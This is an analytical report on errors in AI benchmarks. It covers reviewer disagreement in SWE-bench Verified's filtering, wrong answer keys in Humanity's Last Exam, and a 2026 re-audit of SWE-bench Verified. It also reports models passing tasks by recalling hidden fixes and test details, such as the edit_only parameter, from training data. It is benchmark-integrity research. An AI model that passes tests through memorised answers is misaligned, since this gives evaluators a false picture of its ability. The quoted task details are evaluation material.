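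The instructions use scikit-learn-14520 as the example of a 2 for issue text and of a 3 for tests.

Reviewers also estimated how long the repair would take an experienced engineer, and could report any other major problem. OpenAI took the highest of the three labels for each of the two questions. It removed a task if either result was 2 or above, or if any reviewer had reported another major problem, so one reviewer's objection was enough.

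The question about tests concerns false negatives, where a test rejects a correct solution. Reviewers could report tests that would accept incorrect solutions as another problem, but no question covered this directly, so the results provide little information about how many tests were too weak.

### What the reviewers flagged

The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an underspecified statement and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in all.

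The two flags overlapped heavily. Adding the shares counts every task with both flags twice, and the tasks with at least one flag can't exceed the 68.3% that OpenAI removed. The share with both flags is therefore at least

38.3% + 61.1% − 68.3% = 31.1%.

At least four fifths of the tasks with a flagged statement also had flagged tests, and at most 7.2% of all tasks had a flag on the statement alone. These figures are bounds because OpenAI removed some tasks for other problems.

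Reviewers flagged another 22.8% to 30% of tasks for their tests alone. All three reviewers of each of these tasks thought the issue was clear enough to work from, but at least one found that the tests would reject a reasonable solution. This defect is visible only when someone compares the issue with the tests. Most of these tasks are also underspecified, since their issues allow solutions that the tests reject. The 38.3% figure therefore probably understates how common underspecified tasks were, at least by the reviewers' judgement.

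About 539 of the 1,699 tasks (31.7%) passed the review, and OpenAI chose 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified. It kept as many as possible of the tasks that reviewers expected to take more than an hour, and filled the remaining places at random from the shorter ones. Only 45 of the 500 are long tasks, compared with about 377 (22.2%) in the full sample. If OpenAI included every long task that passed, then only about 12% of the long tasks passed the review, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones.

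A likely reason is that tests for a larger change have more details to depend on. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which reuses OpenAI's published labels, supports this. The reference solution edits an average of 78 lines in tasks where all three reviewers rejected the tests, compared with 14 where all three accepted them. The review therefore changed what the benchmark measures as well as how fairly it measures it. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, conclude that the Verified set mainly tests small, clearly described bug fixes. Reviewers expected 39% of its tasks to take less than 15 minutes and another 52% to take up to an hour.

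### One objection out of three

Taking the highest of three labels makes a review both more sensitive and more wasteful. Suppose that three reviewers work independently and that each wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks. A sound task survives only if all three leave it alone, which happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The rule therefore removes 27.1% of the sound tasks. Suppose also that each reviewer notices half of the real defects. A defective task gets through only if all three miss the defect, with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so the rule catches 87.5% of them. A majority vote would give a very different result:

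| A task is removed if | Sound tasks removed | Defective tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| a single reviewer flags it | 10% | 50% |
| at least two of three flag it | 2.8% | 50% |
| at least one of three flags it | 27.1% | 87.5% |

With these reviewers, a majority vote would protect the sound tasks but catch no more defects than one reviewer would. OpenAI had more tasks than it needed, so it could discard some good ones. It says its filter "is likely to be overzealous", and that it accepted this to have more confidence in the remaining tasks.

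The 87.5% depends on the reviewers' mistakes being independent. In practice some defects are easier to see than others. Suppose that half of them are obvious, so that each reviewer notices 90% of these, and that the other half are subtle, so that each reviewer notices only 10%. On average a reviewer still notices half of all defects. Three reviewers together now catch 99.9% of the obvious defects but only 27.1% of the subtle ones, or 63.5% overall. If all three can see exactly the same half and are blind to the rest, they catch 50%, and the second and third reviewers have added nothing. (Shared habits have the same effect on false alarms, so they would also bring the 27.1% of lost sound tasks closer to 10%.)

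OpenAI's reviewers may have shared blind spots because they had passed the same entrance test and worked from the same instructions. They had also opened the same pull request before judging the issue, so each reviewer, like a task's author, already knew one solution and could overlook gaps in the text. Knowing a solution matters less for the question about tests, because the reviewer has to compare the tests with the issue anyway. No reviewer had to write a solution from the issue without seeing the pull request, which would have avoided the problem.

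One experiment with a language model weakly suggests that seeing the solution and tests makes underspecified issues harder to recognize. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) used gpt-oss-120b to identify underspecified issues and compared its answers with the highest of the three human labels. The model found 24% of the issues that the reviewers had flagged when it saw only the issue, and 10% when it also saw the solution and tests. The experiment tested only one model, and people may behave differently.

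### How far the reviewers agreed

OpenAI published every reviewer's labels, so other researchers could check how often the three reviewers for each task agreed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* divides the labels into acceptable (0 or 1) and unacceptable (2 or 3). By this measure, all three reviewers agreed about the issue in 1,110 of the 1,699 tasks and about the tests in 981, mostly that nothing was seriously wrong. At least one reviewer called the issue underspecified in about 650 tasks, but all three did so in only 61. Objections to the tests were more often unanimous, with all three reviewers objecting in 321 of the roughly 1,040 tasks where at least one did.

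The reviewers evidently shared some standard for flagging issues, though they applied it very differently. If each reviewer had flagged 15% of the issues at random, about 38% would have received at least one flag, as in the real data. But only about six issues would have received flags from all three reviewers, compared with the actual 61.

Oliva and colleagues measured the reviewers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.24 for issues and 0.41 for tests, well below the 0.67 they treat as the minimum for reliable labels. Better training might not have helped much. Seven software engineering researchers, including four of the study's authors, applied OpenAI's rubric to 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set of similar tasks. They studied OpenAI's published labels for a week beforehand and met weekly to discuss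 disagreements, but their agreement never reached 0.67 in seven weeks. Oliva and colleagues conclude that people disagree about what makes an issue clear or a test adequate.

Disagreement among reviewers supports OpenAI's description of its filter as overzealous, because the more often reviewers differ about a sound task, the more likely one of the three is to object. It also affects studies that treat the highest label as the truth. Badertdinov and colleagues compared several language models with the human labels, using a prompt adapted from OpenAI's rubric, and the models found between 5% and 24% of the flagged issues. Some of the flags the models missed may have been one strict reviewer's opinion.

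The reviewers also missed defects. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two researchers reread the tasks on which all three reviewers had agreed. They discarded 148 of the roughly 660 tasks whose tests everyone had accepted, mainly because a test required an exact error message that the issue did not give, and in a few cases because the two researchers could not agree. OpenAI's instructions list error messages as a common problem, and reviewers caught some of these tests. In django-15869, for example, the issue is a request to phase out a feature, and the test requires a particular warning. Reviewers rejected that test for the same reason as the one in scikit-learn-14520.

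Even independent reviewers will sometimes all miss the same defect, so unanimous misses don't prove that the reviewers shared a blind spot. But the misses can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on the share of unfair tests the reviewers caught. The reviewers flagged the tests of about 1,038 tasks. If all of those flags were correct, and the 148 discarded tasks were the only misses, the reviewers caught 1,038 of 1,186 unfair sets of tests, or 87.5%. The real figure was probably lower, because some flags were false alarms and the two researchers looked for only one kind of unfair test. Brand and Denain estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are still faulty.

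### Fairer tasks or easier ones

OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, on SWE-bench Verified. A model's score also depends on its *scaffold*, the software through which it searches and edits the code. With Agentless, the best open-source scaffold at the time, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI took this as confirmation that the original benchmark had underestimated models' abilities. Scores have since risen. By October 2026, a model with only 9 billion parameters, trained for *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

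The two GPT-4o scores also show that some of the removed tasks could be solved. If the model solved 33.2% of the surviving tasks, which were 31.7% of the sample, those tasks contributed about 10.5 points of its 16% score. The other 5.5 points must have come from removed tasks, which means it solved about 8% of them. Some of these successes may be due to weak tests, or to the model having seen the fixes during training, since the projects are public. Others were probably on sound tasks that one reviewer had rejected.

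The removal of many long tasks does not fully explain the higher score on SWE-bench Verified, because scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the reviewers' time estimates and averaged results over several scaffolds. The rise was clearest in the two groups with the shortest estimates, which contain most of the tasks. Between the full SWE-bench and SWE-bench Lite, whose builders had picked simpler tasks, scores within each group stayed roughly the same, as expected when a new set only has a larger share of easy tasks.

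A rough calculation also suggests that the loss of long tasks can explain fewer than 3 of the 17 points that GPT-4o gained on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks of under an hour made up 77.8% of the original sample and 91% of SWE-bench Verified. This change would raise the score most if GPT-4o could solve none of the longer tasks. In that case, its original score of 16% would mean that it solved 20.6% of the shorter ones, and the same rate would give it 18.7% on SWE-bench Verified. A shift among the shorter tasks towards those of under 15 minutes could explain a little more of the gain.

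The difficulty levels are crude, however, because the reviewers estimated the times without doing the repairs. Brand and Denain report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers attempt four of the tasks rated at less than 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The surviving tasks also tend to have much smaller reference solutions than the removed ones, so they may be easier even within the same level. OpenAI's comparison shows that the changed mix of levels was not the main cause of the higher score, but some of the gain within each level could still come from easier tasks. Comparing tasks that match in both estimated time and reference solution size would give a better idea of how much.

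## Humanity's Last Exam rechecked, 2025 to early 2026

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) for the benchmark. If a question leaves something out, its writer overlooked the gap, unlike in SWE-bench, whose tasks were mined from existing material. Each HLE question has a short answer and a worked solution (the *rationale*), and reviewers read the questions before release.

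The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled Humanity's Last Exam after leading models had passed 90% on MMLU (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). The public set has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics and the rest in subjects ranging from physics and medicine to classics. About a quarter of all the questions are multiple-choice, and the others need an exact answer, such as a number or a name.

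### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Before submission, each question was tested on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model answered correctly, since that might be a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

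Human reviewers with graduate degrees then chose questions in their own fields. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe two rounds. In the first, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its contributor improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers picked the final questions from those that had done well. After release, the organisers ran a "bug bounty", in which anyone could report an error.

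Under the instructions to reviewers, a question should ask for something precise and have an "objectively correct, univocal answer". But Phan and colleagues put the review time at three to five minutes per question, compared with about 27 minutes for each of OpenAI's reviews of SWE-bench tasks. The reviewers' job was to check whether the question fitted the guidelines, and they did not have to verify a rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

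A reviewer can notice a missing unit or an undefined symbol in five minutes. Checking that an answer is the only correct one usually requires solving the problem or looking for other valid answers, as the workers who re-annotated Natural Questions did. HLE's questions typically need graduate-level expertise, so its reviewers could rarely have done this in five minutes. They had to approve questions as having only one correct answer based largely on their wording.

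The automatic grader, a language model called o3-mini, compares each response with the stored answer and is instructed not to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. It can therefore mark a valid answer to an ambiguous question as wrong.

### How a difficulty filter collects faulty questions

Models fail some questions because they are hard and others because they are faulty, and HLE's filter accepted both. The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contributors submit 1,000 questions and that 5% of them are flawed. Suppose also that the models fail 95% of the flawed questions but only 15% of the sound ones. The filter then passes

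50 × 0.95 = 47.5 flawed questions and 950 × 0.15 = 142.5 sound ones.

Flawed questions now make up 47.5 of 190, or 25%. The contributors wrote no worse than before, but the filter removed most of their sound questions. To bring the share back down to 5%, reviewers would have to catch 84% of the flawed questions without rejecting any sound ones.

In general, let d be the flawed share of the submissions, F the fraction of flawed questions that the models fail, and S the fraction of sound ones that they fail. The ratio of flawed to sound questions after the filter is

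(d / (1 − d)) × (F / S).

In the example, the ratio of flawed to sound questions rises from 1:19 to 1:3. As models improve, they fail fewer sound questions, so flawed ones make up a larger share of those accepted. If the models failed only 5% of the sound questions, half of the accepted ones would be flawed. An exam that keeps only questions stronger models fail therefore needs better review than its predecessor to be equally reliable.

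Nobody knows the real values of d, F and S for HLE. About 19% of its logged attempts passed, the same share as in the invented example, but some attempts were probably repeats. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to alter the question, for instance by changing the number of answer choices. A contributor who rewrites a question until the models fail may have made the problem deeper or only made the wording more obscure, and the website shows the same encouraging result in both cases.

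The filter also lets through some kinds of defect more often than others. If the answer key is wrong, a model passes only by making the same mistake as the author, so F is high. If the question is ambiguous, a model may happen to interpret it as the author did, as models did with many of the faulty problems in GSM8K, so F is lower. With an F of 50% instead of 95%, the flawed share in the example would grow from 5% to 15%. The ambiguous questions that survive will tend to be those whose author intended the less usual reading.

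A later filter probably had a similar effect. The organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search and incorrectly without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. This could remove questions whose listed answers were supported by published sources, but it would keep those whose answers the sources contradicted, because a model that found the sources would be marked wrong.

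### FutureHouse's audit of biology and chemistry

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents to search and summarise scientific papers, tried its agent on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and found some of them puzzling. It then asked experts in the two fields to evaluate the answers and their rationales. Skarlinski, Laurent, Bou and White published the results in July 2025 as *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. For 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions in these subjects, they found directly conflicting evidence in peer-reviewed literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as a combination of human review and AI analysis. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

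FutureHouse had a stake in the audit's outcome. A few months earlier, Rodriques and Skarlinski (2025) had announced in *PaperQA2 achieves SOTA performance on RAG-QA Arena's science benchmark* that FutureHouse's agent beat every other tool on a set of science questions by more than 10 points. A developer that competes on such scores has a reason to look for faults in a test that its agent does poorly on. The audit also treated published papers, which FutureHouse's agent works from, as the authority.

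FutureHouse's 95% margin of error, ± 3.7%, looks too small. By the usual formula, a margin that narrow requires about 580 questions, but HLE has only about 450 in biology, medicine and chemistry, including those with images. The figure would be right for one standard error (roughly half of a 95% margin) in a sample of 150. If FutureHouse reported the standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 36%. A correction for sampling a large part of a small set could also have narrowed the margin.

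FutureHouse's own examples show that the 29% combines different defects. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key gives oganesson. Physicists have made only five atoms of it, theory predicts it would be a solid, and papers that list the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A solver who counts only naturally occurring gases would answer radon. The question is underspecified because it leaves open whether a few atoms made in a laboratory count as terrestrial matter, and whether "noble gas" means any element in that column of the periodic table.

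Another question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after it is punctured in a sterile environment, and the answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the American standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring an ampule's contents to be used immediately. The question's wording is clear enough, but its key is probably wrong.

In a third case, the auditors could neither confirm nor clearly refute the answer. The question asks which of several foods adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the listed answer is nectar. The contributor's rationale mentions several papers that report this, but FutureHouse found no such reports for snakeflies, only for related insects.

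Like OpenAI's reviewers, FutureHouse's experts had seen the expected answer, so they were better placed to find wrong answers than missing conditions.

### The organisers' reply

Phan and colleagues replied in a September 2025 revision of their paper. They had reviewed a biology, chemistry and health subset themselves and found an "expert disagreement rate" of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

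Most of the difference between the organisers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may come from how they decided which questions to count as wrong. FutureHouse counted a question if published evidence directly conflicted with its answer. The organisers used several reviewers and argued that a fair check should also let the question's author respond. If one reviewer's objection is enough to count a question, as in OpenAI's review of SWE-bench, the organisers' figure comes within 4 points of FutureHouse's, a gap that sampling error could easily produce.

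The *Nature* article estimates a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, based on audits that the organisers carried out before release. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, which the ordinary reviewers didn't have to do. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble, such as open-ended ones and those that depended on rounded numbers. They then audited a second sample of 200 questions, which gives the 15.4% a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The article's abstract nevertheless describes every question's solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

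The organisers give several reasons why outside reviewers might wrongly reject a question. A reviewer may not know an old paper that confirms the answer. Some contributors drew on their own experiments, which a literature search won't find. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, but the reviewers looked for independent proof of the answer.

The last point is a fair defence of the snakefly question. Three of its single options are foods from New Zealand, where nobody has found a snakefly, and both combined options include one of those foods. That leaves nectar and fungus, and a solver can reasonably choose nectar without having seen a published record. Most people who take multiple-choice tests would approach it this way, so the unstated convention does little harm.

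The argument that relies on a contributor's own experiments is less reassuring. If only the contributor has seen the evidence, a reviewer can't confirm the answer, and a solver who reasons well from the published literature may be marked wrong.

Rebuttals from question authors are also more reliable for disputed answers than for missing conditions. If a critic has misread a source, the author can point to the right passage and show that the answer is correct. If the question omits a condition, the author can supply it in the discussion, and everyone may then agree that the answer is right, but solvers still see only the original text. A review that continues until auditors and authors agree may therefore clear some underspecified questions.

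### The 2,500 questions sorted

In February 2026 a team from Alibaba, including the developers of its Qwen models, published *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a recheck of the entire public set. They examined each item's question, answer and rationale separately.

Outside experts first judged all three parts, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts weighed both kinds of evidence and kept a question unchanged only if they had positive reason to think that both its text and its answer were sound. For questions that looked faulty but repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections that preserved what the question was meant to test. Internal experts then chose or combined the proposals.

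| Outcome | Questions | Share of HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Left uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

The 73% figure overstates how much of HLE is wrong, because many revisions corrected only the rationale, which neither the solver nor the grader uses. The method also accounts for part of the uncertain group. The repair teams worked only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and sent questions from fields with less settled standards to the uncertain group. The remaining fields (engineering, the humanities, the social sciences and miscellaneous subjects) make up about 22% of HLE.

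The published scores allow an estimate of how many questions had defects that could affect a result. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision, and gave separate scores for those whose text or answer they had changed. If w is the share of questions they changed in this way, the gain on the whole set should be w times the gain on the changed questions. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, so

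w = 9.95 / 38.04 ≈ 0.26.

The results for four of the other six models lead to almost exactly the same share, 26%. If questions with images needed changes as often as those without, about 650 of the 2,500 questions had a change to their text or answer. That would mean over 40% of the 1,143 revisions affected only the rationale. The 26% is close to the figures for biology and chemistry, but it covers every subject and excludes any defects that remain in the uncertain group.

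### Unclear questions and wrong answers

Zhai and colleagues sort defects into 19 types, of which 5 concern the question, 10 the rationale and 4 the answer. Two of the question types correspond to underspecification. A "semantic error" is a statement that is ambiguous, contradictory or underspecified, and "missing information" means that the question omits a condition the solver needs to reach a unique answer. A wrong answer key falls under "incorrect answer". For each subject, the next table gives the most common question defect, its share of all question defects, and the share of answer defects that are incorrect answers.

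| Subject | Commonest question defect | Wrong answers among answer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Faulty notation or terminology (40.0%) | 89.4% |
| Physics | Ambiguous or contradictory statement (57.1%) | 80.0% |
| Chemistry | Faulty notation or terminology (56.5%) | 71.4% |
| Biology and medicine | Incorrect factual premise (33.3%) | 97.2% |
| Computer science | Faulty notation or terminology (94.6%) | 78.1% |

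Ambiguity is the most common defect only in physics, where it accounts for 57.1% of question defects. The repair teams recorded few physics defects of any kind, so that share may represent only a handful of questions. In computer science, ambiguous statements and missing information together make up at most 5.4% of question defects, because the rest are notation problems. The maximum is 43.5% in chemistry and 60% in mathematics. These percentages are shares of the defects in question texts, so they don't show how many HLE questions are ambiguous.

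Among the items that did not pass unchanged, wrong answers outnumbered faulty questions by more than four to one in mathematics, biology and medicine. In mathematics, over 92% of these items had a valid question, while 36.8% had an invalid answer. The figures for biology and medicine are similar. In MMLU, faulty questions were more common than wrong answers.

A likely explanation is that HLE's selection process let wrong answers through more easily than unclear wording. The filter kept almost every question with a wrong answer key but only some of the ambiguous ones, and the reviewers who came next had to read each question but didn't have to check its answer.

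The uncertain labels complicate this comparison. Among the physics questions that did not pass unchanged, experts judged the text valid in only 30% and marked most of the rest uncertain rather than invalid. According to Zhai and colleagues, such cases typically stem from underspecified assumptions, ambiguous notation, incomplete derivations and implicit conventions. The 689 questions that nobody repaired may therefore include many underspecified ones. An expert can correct a wrong answer by solving the problem, but repairing an ambiguous question requires knowing what its author meant.

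One of the repaired questions shows how hard it can be to distinguish a wrong answer from an underspecified question. It concerns *speculative decoding*, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics processors carry out the two jobs with slightly different calculations and so produce slightly different probabilities. The auditors classified this answer as incorrect and changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who has run such a system could defend the original answer. It would be just as reasonable to say that the question didn't specify whether it meant the algorithm or a real machine.

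### What the corrections did to scores

On the corrected set, models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%. The ranking of the seven models stayed the same, except that two were no longer tied. The corrections removed 11% to 15% of each model's failures, a much smaller share than in the older arithmetic sets, where models were already close to a perfect score.

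Once corrected, the changed questions were also easier than the others. Grok 4.1 scored 8% on them before correction and 43% afterwards, while its results imply a score of about 24% on the questions whose text and answer stayed the same. GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the corrected questions and about 40% on the rest. Selecting questions that models failed would produce this pattern. A sound question got into HLE only if it was hard, but an easy question could get in if its answer key was wrong, and models would do well on it once the key was corrected.

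Part of the 7 to 10 points may also come from the way the auditors chose the new answers. The experts had the models' earlier responses and suggested repairs as additional evidence, so some new answers could have shifted towards those that models tend to produce, which would raise scores without making the key more accurate. The unchanged group also still contains the uncertain questions, some of which are probably faulty. The published scores are not enough to separate these causes.

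Zhai and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer. On items with faulty question text, average confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points after repair, but it barely changed over the whole set. Low confidence could therefore help auditors find unclear questions, although models also report low confidence on questions that are merely difficult.

HLE's organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update in response to error reports. They expect researchers to move to it once models approach the "noise ceiling" of the original. If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong or disputable and a perfect solver lost all of those points, the ceiling would be about 85%.

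## The 2026 re-audit of SWE-bench Verified

By mid-2025, developers routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they released new models. They had reason to trust its 500 tasks, since three reviewers had cleared each one in 2024. In June 2025, Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were still faulty.

To estimate how many tasks were invalid, Brand and Denain started with 85 tasks that five leading submissions to the benchmark's public leaderboard had all failed. They examined 40 of these by hand for unclear issues and overly strict tests, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same share of all 85 is invalid, that makes about 30 tasks, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved brings the total to 10%. They judged strictly because they wanted an upper limit. For instance,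 one issue reported a failure with negative hours, and they counted the task as faulty because its tests also covered negative minutes. But their calculation assumes that tasks solved by three or more submissions have no faults.

Brand and Denain also took confidence from the fact that the projects' maintainers had merged every reference solution. A merge shows that the maintainers wanted the change, but not that someone outside the project could work out from the issue what the tests require.

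OpenAI, which made the benchmark, rechecked it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and found many more faults. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. Mia Glaese, a co-author of the 2024 release, discussed the recheck in *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a Latent Space podcast interview.

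### The tasks that o3 did not reliably solve

OpenAI ran o3, one of its reasoning models, on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and a second team checked any problem they reported. This audit had a better safeguard against false alarms than the one in 2024, when a single reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task. OpenAI doesn't say how often the engineers agreed or how many of their reports the second team rejected.

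The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. OpenAI describes these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person, and divides them into three groups:

- 35.5% of the 138 (49 tasks) have overly strict tests.
- 18.8% (26 tasks) have tests for functionality that the statement never mentions.
- 5.1% (7 tasks) have other problems.

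The tests demand something the statement leaves out in at least 75 of the 82 tasks.

The task pylint-4551 illustrates the overly strict tests. Pylint, which checks Python code, includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's parts. A user complained that pyreverse ignored *type hints*, which are notes programmers can add to Python code, for example to mark that a value is meant to be a string. The user asked to see "a : String" in the diagram. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function, get_annotation, as part of the fix, and the hidden test file imports that function by name.

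The issue never mentions a function of that name, so a solver could produce perfect diagrams without creating one. Python would then raise an ImportError while loading the test file, and the solver would fail before any test ran. Jimenez and colleagues had designed a filter to remove tasks whose tests produce this error on the old code, and OpenAI doesn't explain how pylint-4551 got past it. The three reviewers in 2024 also missed the problem.

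The task description for sympy-18199 leaves out whole pieces of the required work. SymPy is a Python library for mathematics, and its function nthroot_mod looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. In the issue's example, a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. Both 0⁵ and 17 × 17 leave remainder 0 when divided by 17, so 0 is a root.

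That bug is clearly described, but the original pull request fixed three issues. It also made the function work when the modulus p is not prime. SWE-bench took the task statement from one of the three issues and the tests from the whole pull request. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

### A minimum for the whole benchmark

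The 59.4% is not an error rate for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI selected tasks by a model's failures, which concentrates flawed tasks just as the difficulty filter for Humanity's Last Exam did, and it did not review the other 362. The audit does give a minimum for the whole set:

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82, and 82 / 500 = 16.4%.

The reviewers who cleared the benchmark in 2024 were therefore wrong about at least one task in six, if the later engineers were right.

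A solver that failed all 82 flawed tasks and passed everything else would score 83.6%. This is a rough ceiling for a solver with no unfair knowledge, and the best score in February 2026 was 2.7 points below it. At that level, a new model's gain of a point or two could easily come from flawed tasks.

The ceiling depends on three assumptions. The engineers must have been right about all 82 tasks. The 362 unreviewed tasks must accept every correct solution, or the ceiling is lower. And no solver may pass a flawed task honestly, which is the least plausible of the three. The 138 tasks are those that o3 did not solve *consistently*, so it may have solved some of the flawed ones in some of its 64 runs. A solver who has to choose between two reasonable designs will sometimes choose the one that the tests accept. If honest solvers pass a fraction g of the flawed tasks, the ceiling becomes

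83.6% + g × 16.4%,

which is 87.7% when g is one quarter.

Models may have been further from finishing the sound tasks than the 2.7-point gap between 80.9% and 83.6%. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its audit had identified as almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 flawed tasks, they are worth 6.2 points. A model that scored 80.9% by solving the same 31 would have earned only 74.7 of the 83.6 points available on sound tasks, and would still be failing about 45 of them.

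### Requirements that a model remembers

A solver can meet an unstated requirement by guessing it, inferring it from the project's code, or remembering it. A model could remember it because the public code and documentation it was trained on may include the finished fix, the discussion that led to it, and the release notes that announced it, none of which existed when the issue was written.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 relied on its memory of Django to pass django-14725. The hidden tests use a new parameter named edit_only, which the task statement does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, the model noted that a parameter of this name might have been added in about Django 4.1 or 4.2 and that the code it was given probably predated it, so it decided to add the parameter. A developer with only the issue and the old code would not have known about edit_only. Because the model passed,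 the task looks fair to anyone who sees only the score.

To find out how widespread such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task statement, reference solution and tests, and GPT-5 adapted its questions to draw out details. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of original fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave a complete fix after seeing only the task's identification number. OpenAI published examples of this recall but did not report how often it occurred.

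In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models a task's identification number and a few fragments of the issue, with no access to the code, and revealed more of the issue in each round. Human experts judged whether the answers contained details specific to the task that the prompt had not yet supplied. Every model gave such details for more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. That figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which general familiarity with a project might allow. Each model recalled actual lines of the fix or details of the tests in more than 18% of the tasks.

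A second experiment measured how much the models' scores depended on familiarity with the projects. Chen and colleagues disguised the projects by renaming their parts, reordering their functions, rewriting some of the code and rewording the issues, without changing how the software behaved. The models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. To check whether the disguise had made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues also applied it to tasks created after the models' release. Scores on those tasks held up, which suggests that the models had been relying on their knowledge of the familiar versions. Neither experiment tested whether the details the models remembered were the ones missing from the task statements.

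Scores have since risen well above the rough ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in the spring of 2026. By September, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 97.0%, or 485 tasks, on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard that runs every model through the same simple scaffold. Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed, even if it solved all 418 others. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

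Either these models had memorised many of the missing details, or many of the 82 tasks were more solvable than OpenAI's engineers thought. Anthropic, which makes both models, tested for memorisation in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It had a model compare every solution with the reference solution and estimate the probability that it was memorised, discounting similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic then rescored the models without the suspicious tasks. At the main setting, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks, Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and points to similar gains on private benchmarks.

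The results rule out wholesale copying as the main cause. They are weaker evidence about missing requirements, because a model needs to remember very little to satisfy one. A solution to django-14725 could use the name edit_only and otherwise look nothing like the original, so a comparison of whole solutions might well treat it as independent work. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed roughly level as the suspicious tasks were added back, while the older models' rates fell. It says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder ones.

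High scores make such tasks harder to find when auditors look only at the tasks a model fails. OpenAI found the 82 underspecified tasks because it started from a model that often failed them. An auditor who started from Claude Opus 5's failures would have only 15 tasks to read and would miss at least 67 of the 82.

### PAIChecker and the other 362 tasks

Wang, Xu and He (2026) examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand before building *PAIChecker*, the automatic checker their paper is named after. For each task, they compared the issue with the pull request, including the discussions, code reviews and later changes that a solver never sees. They classified 68 tasks (13.6%) as *misaligned*, meaning that the pull request did not match the issue. They sorted the mismatches into five patterns, and some tasks show more than one.

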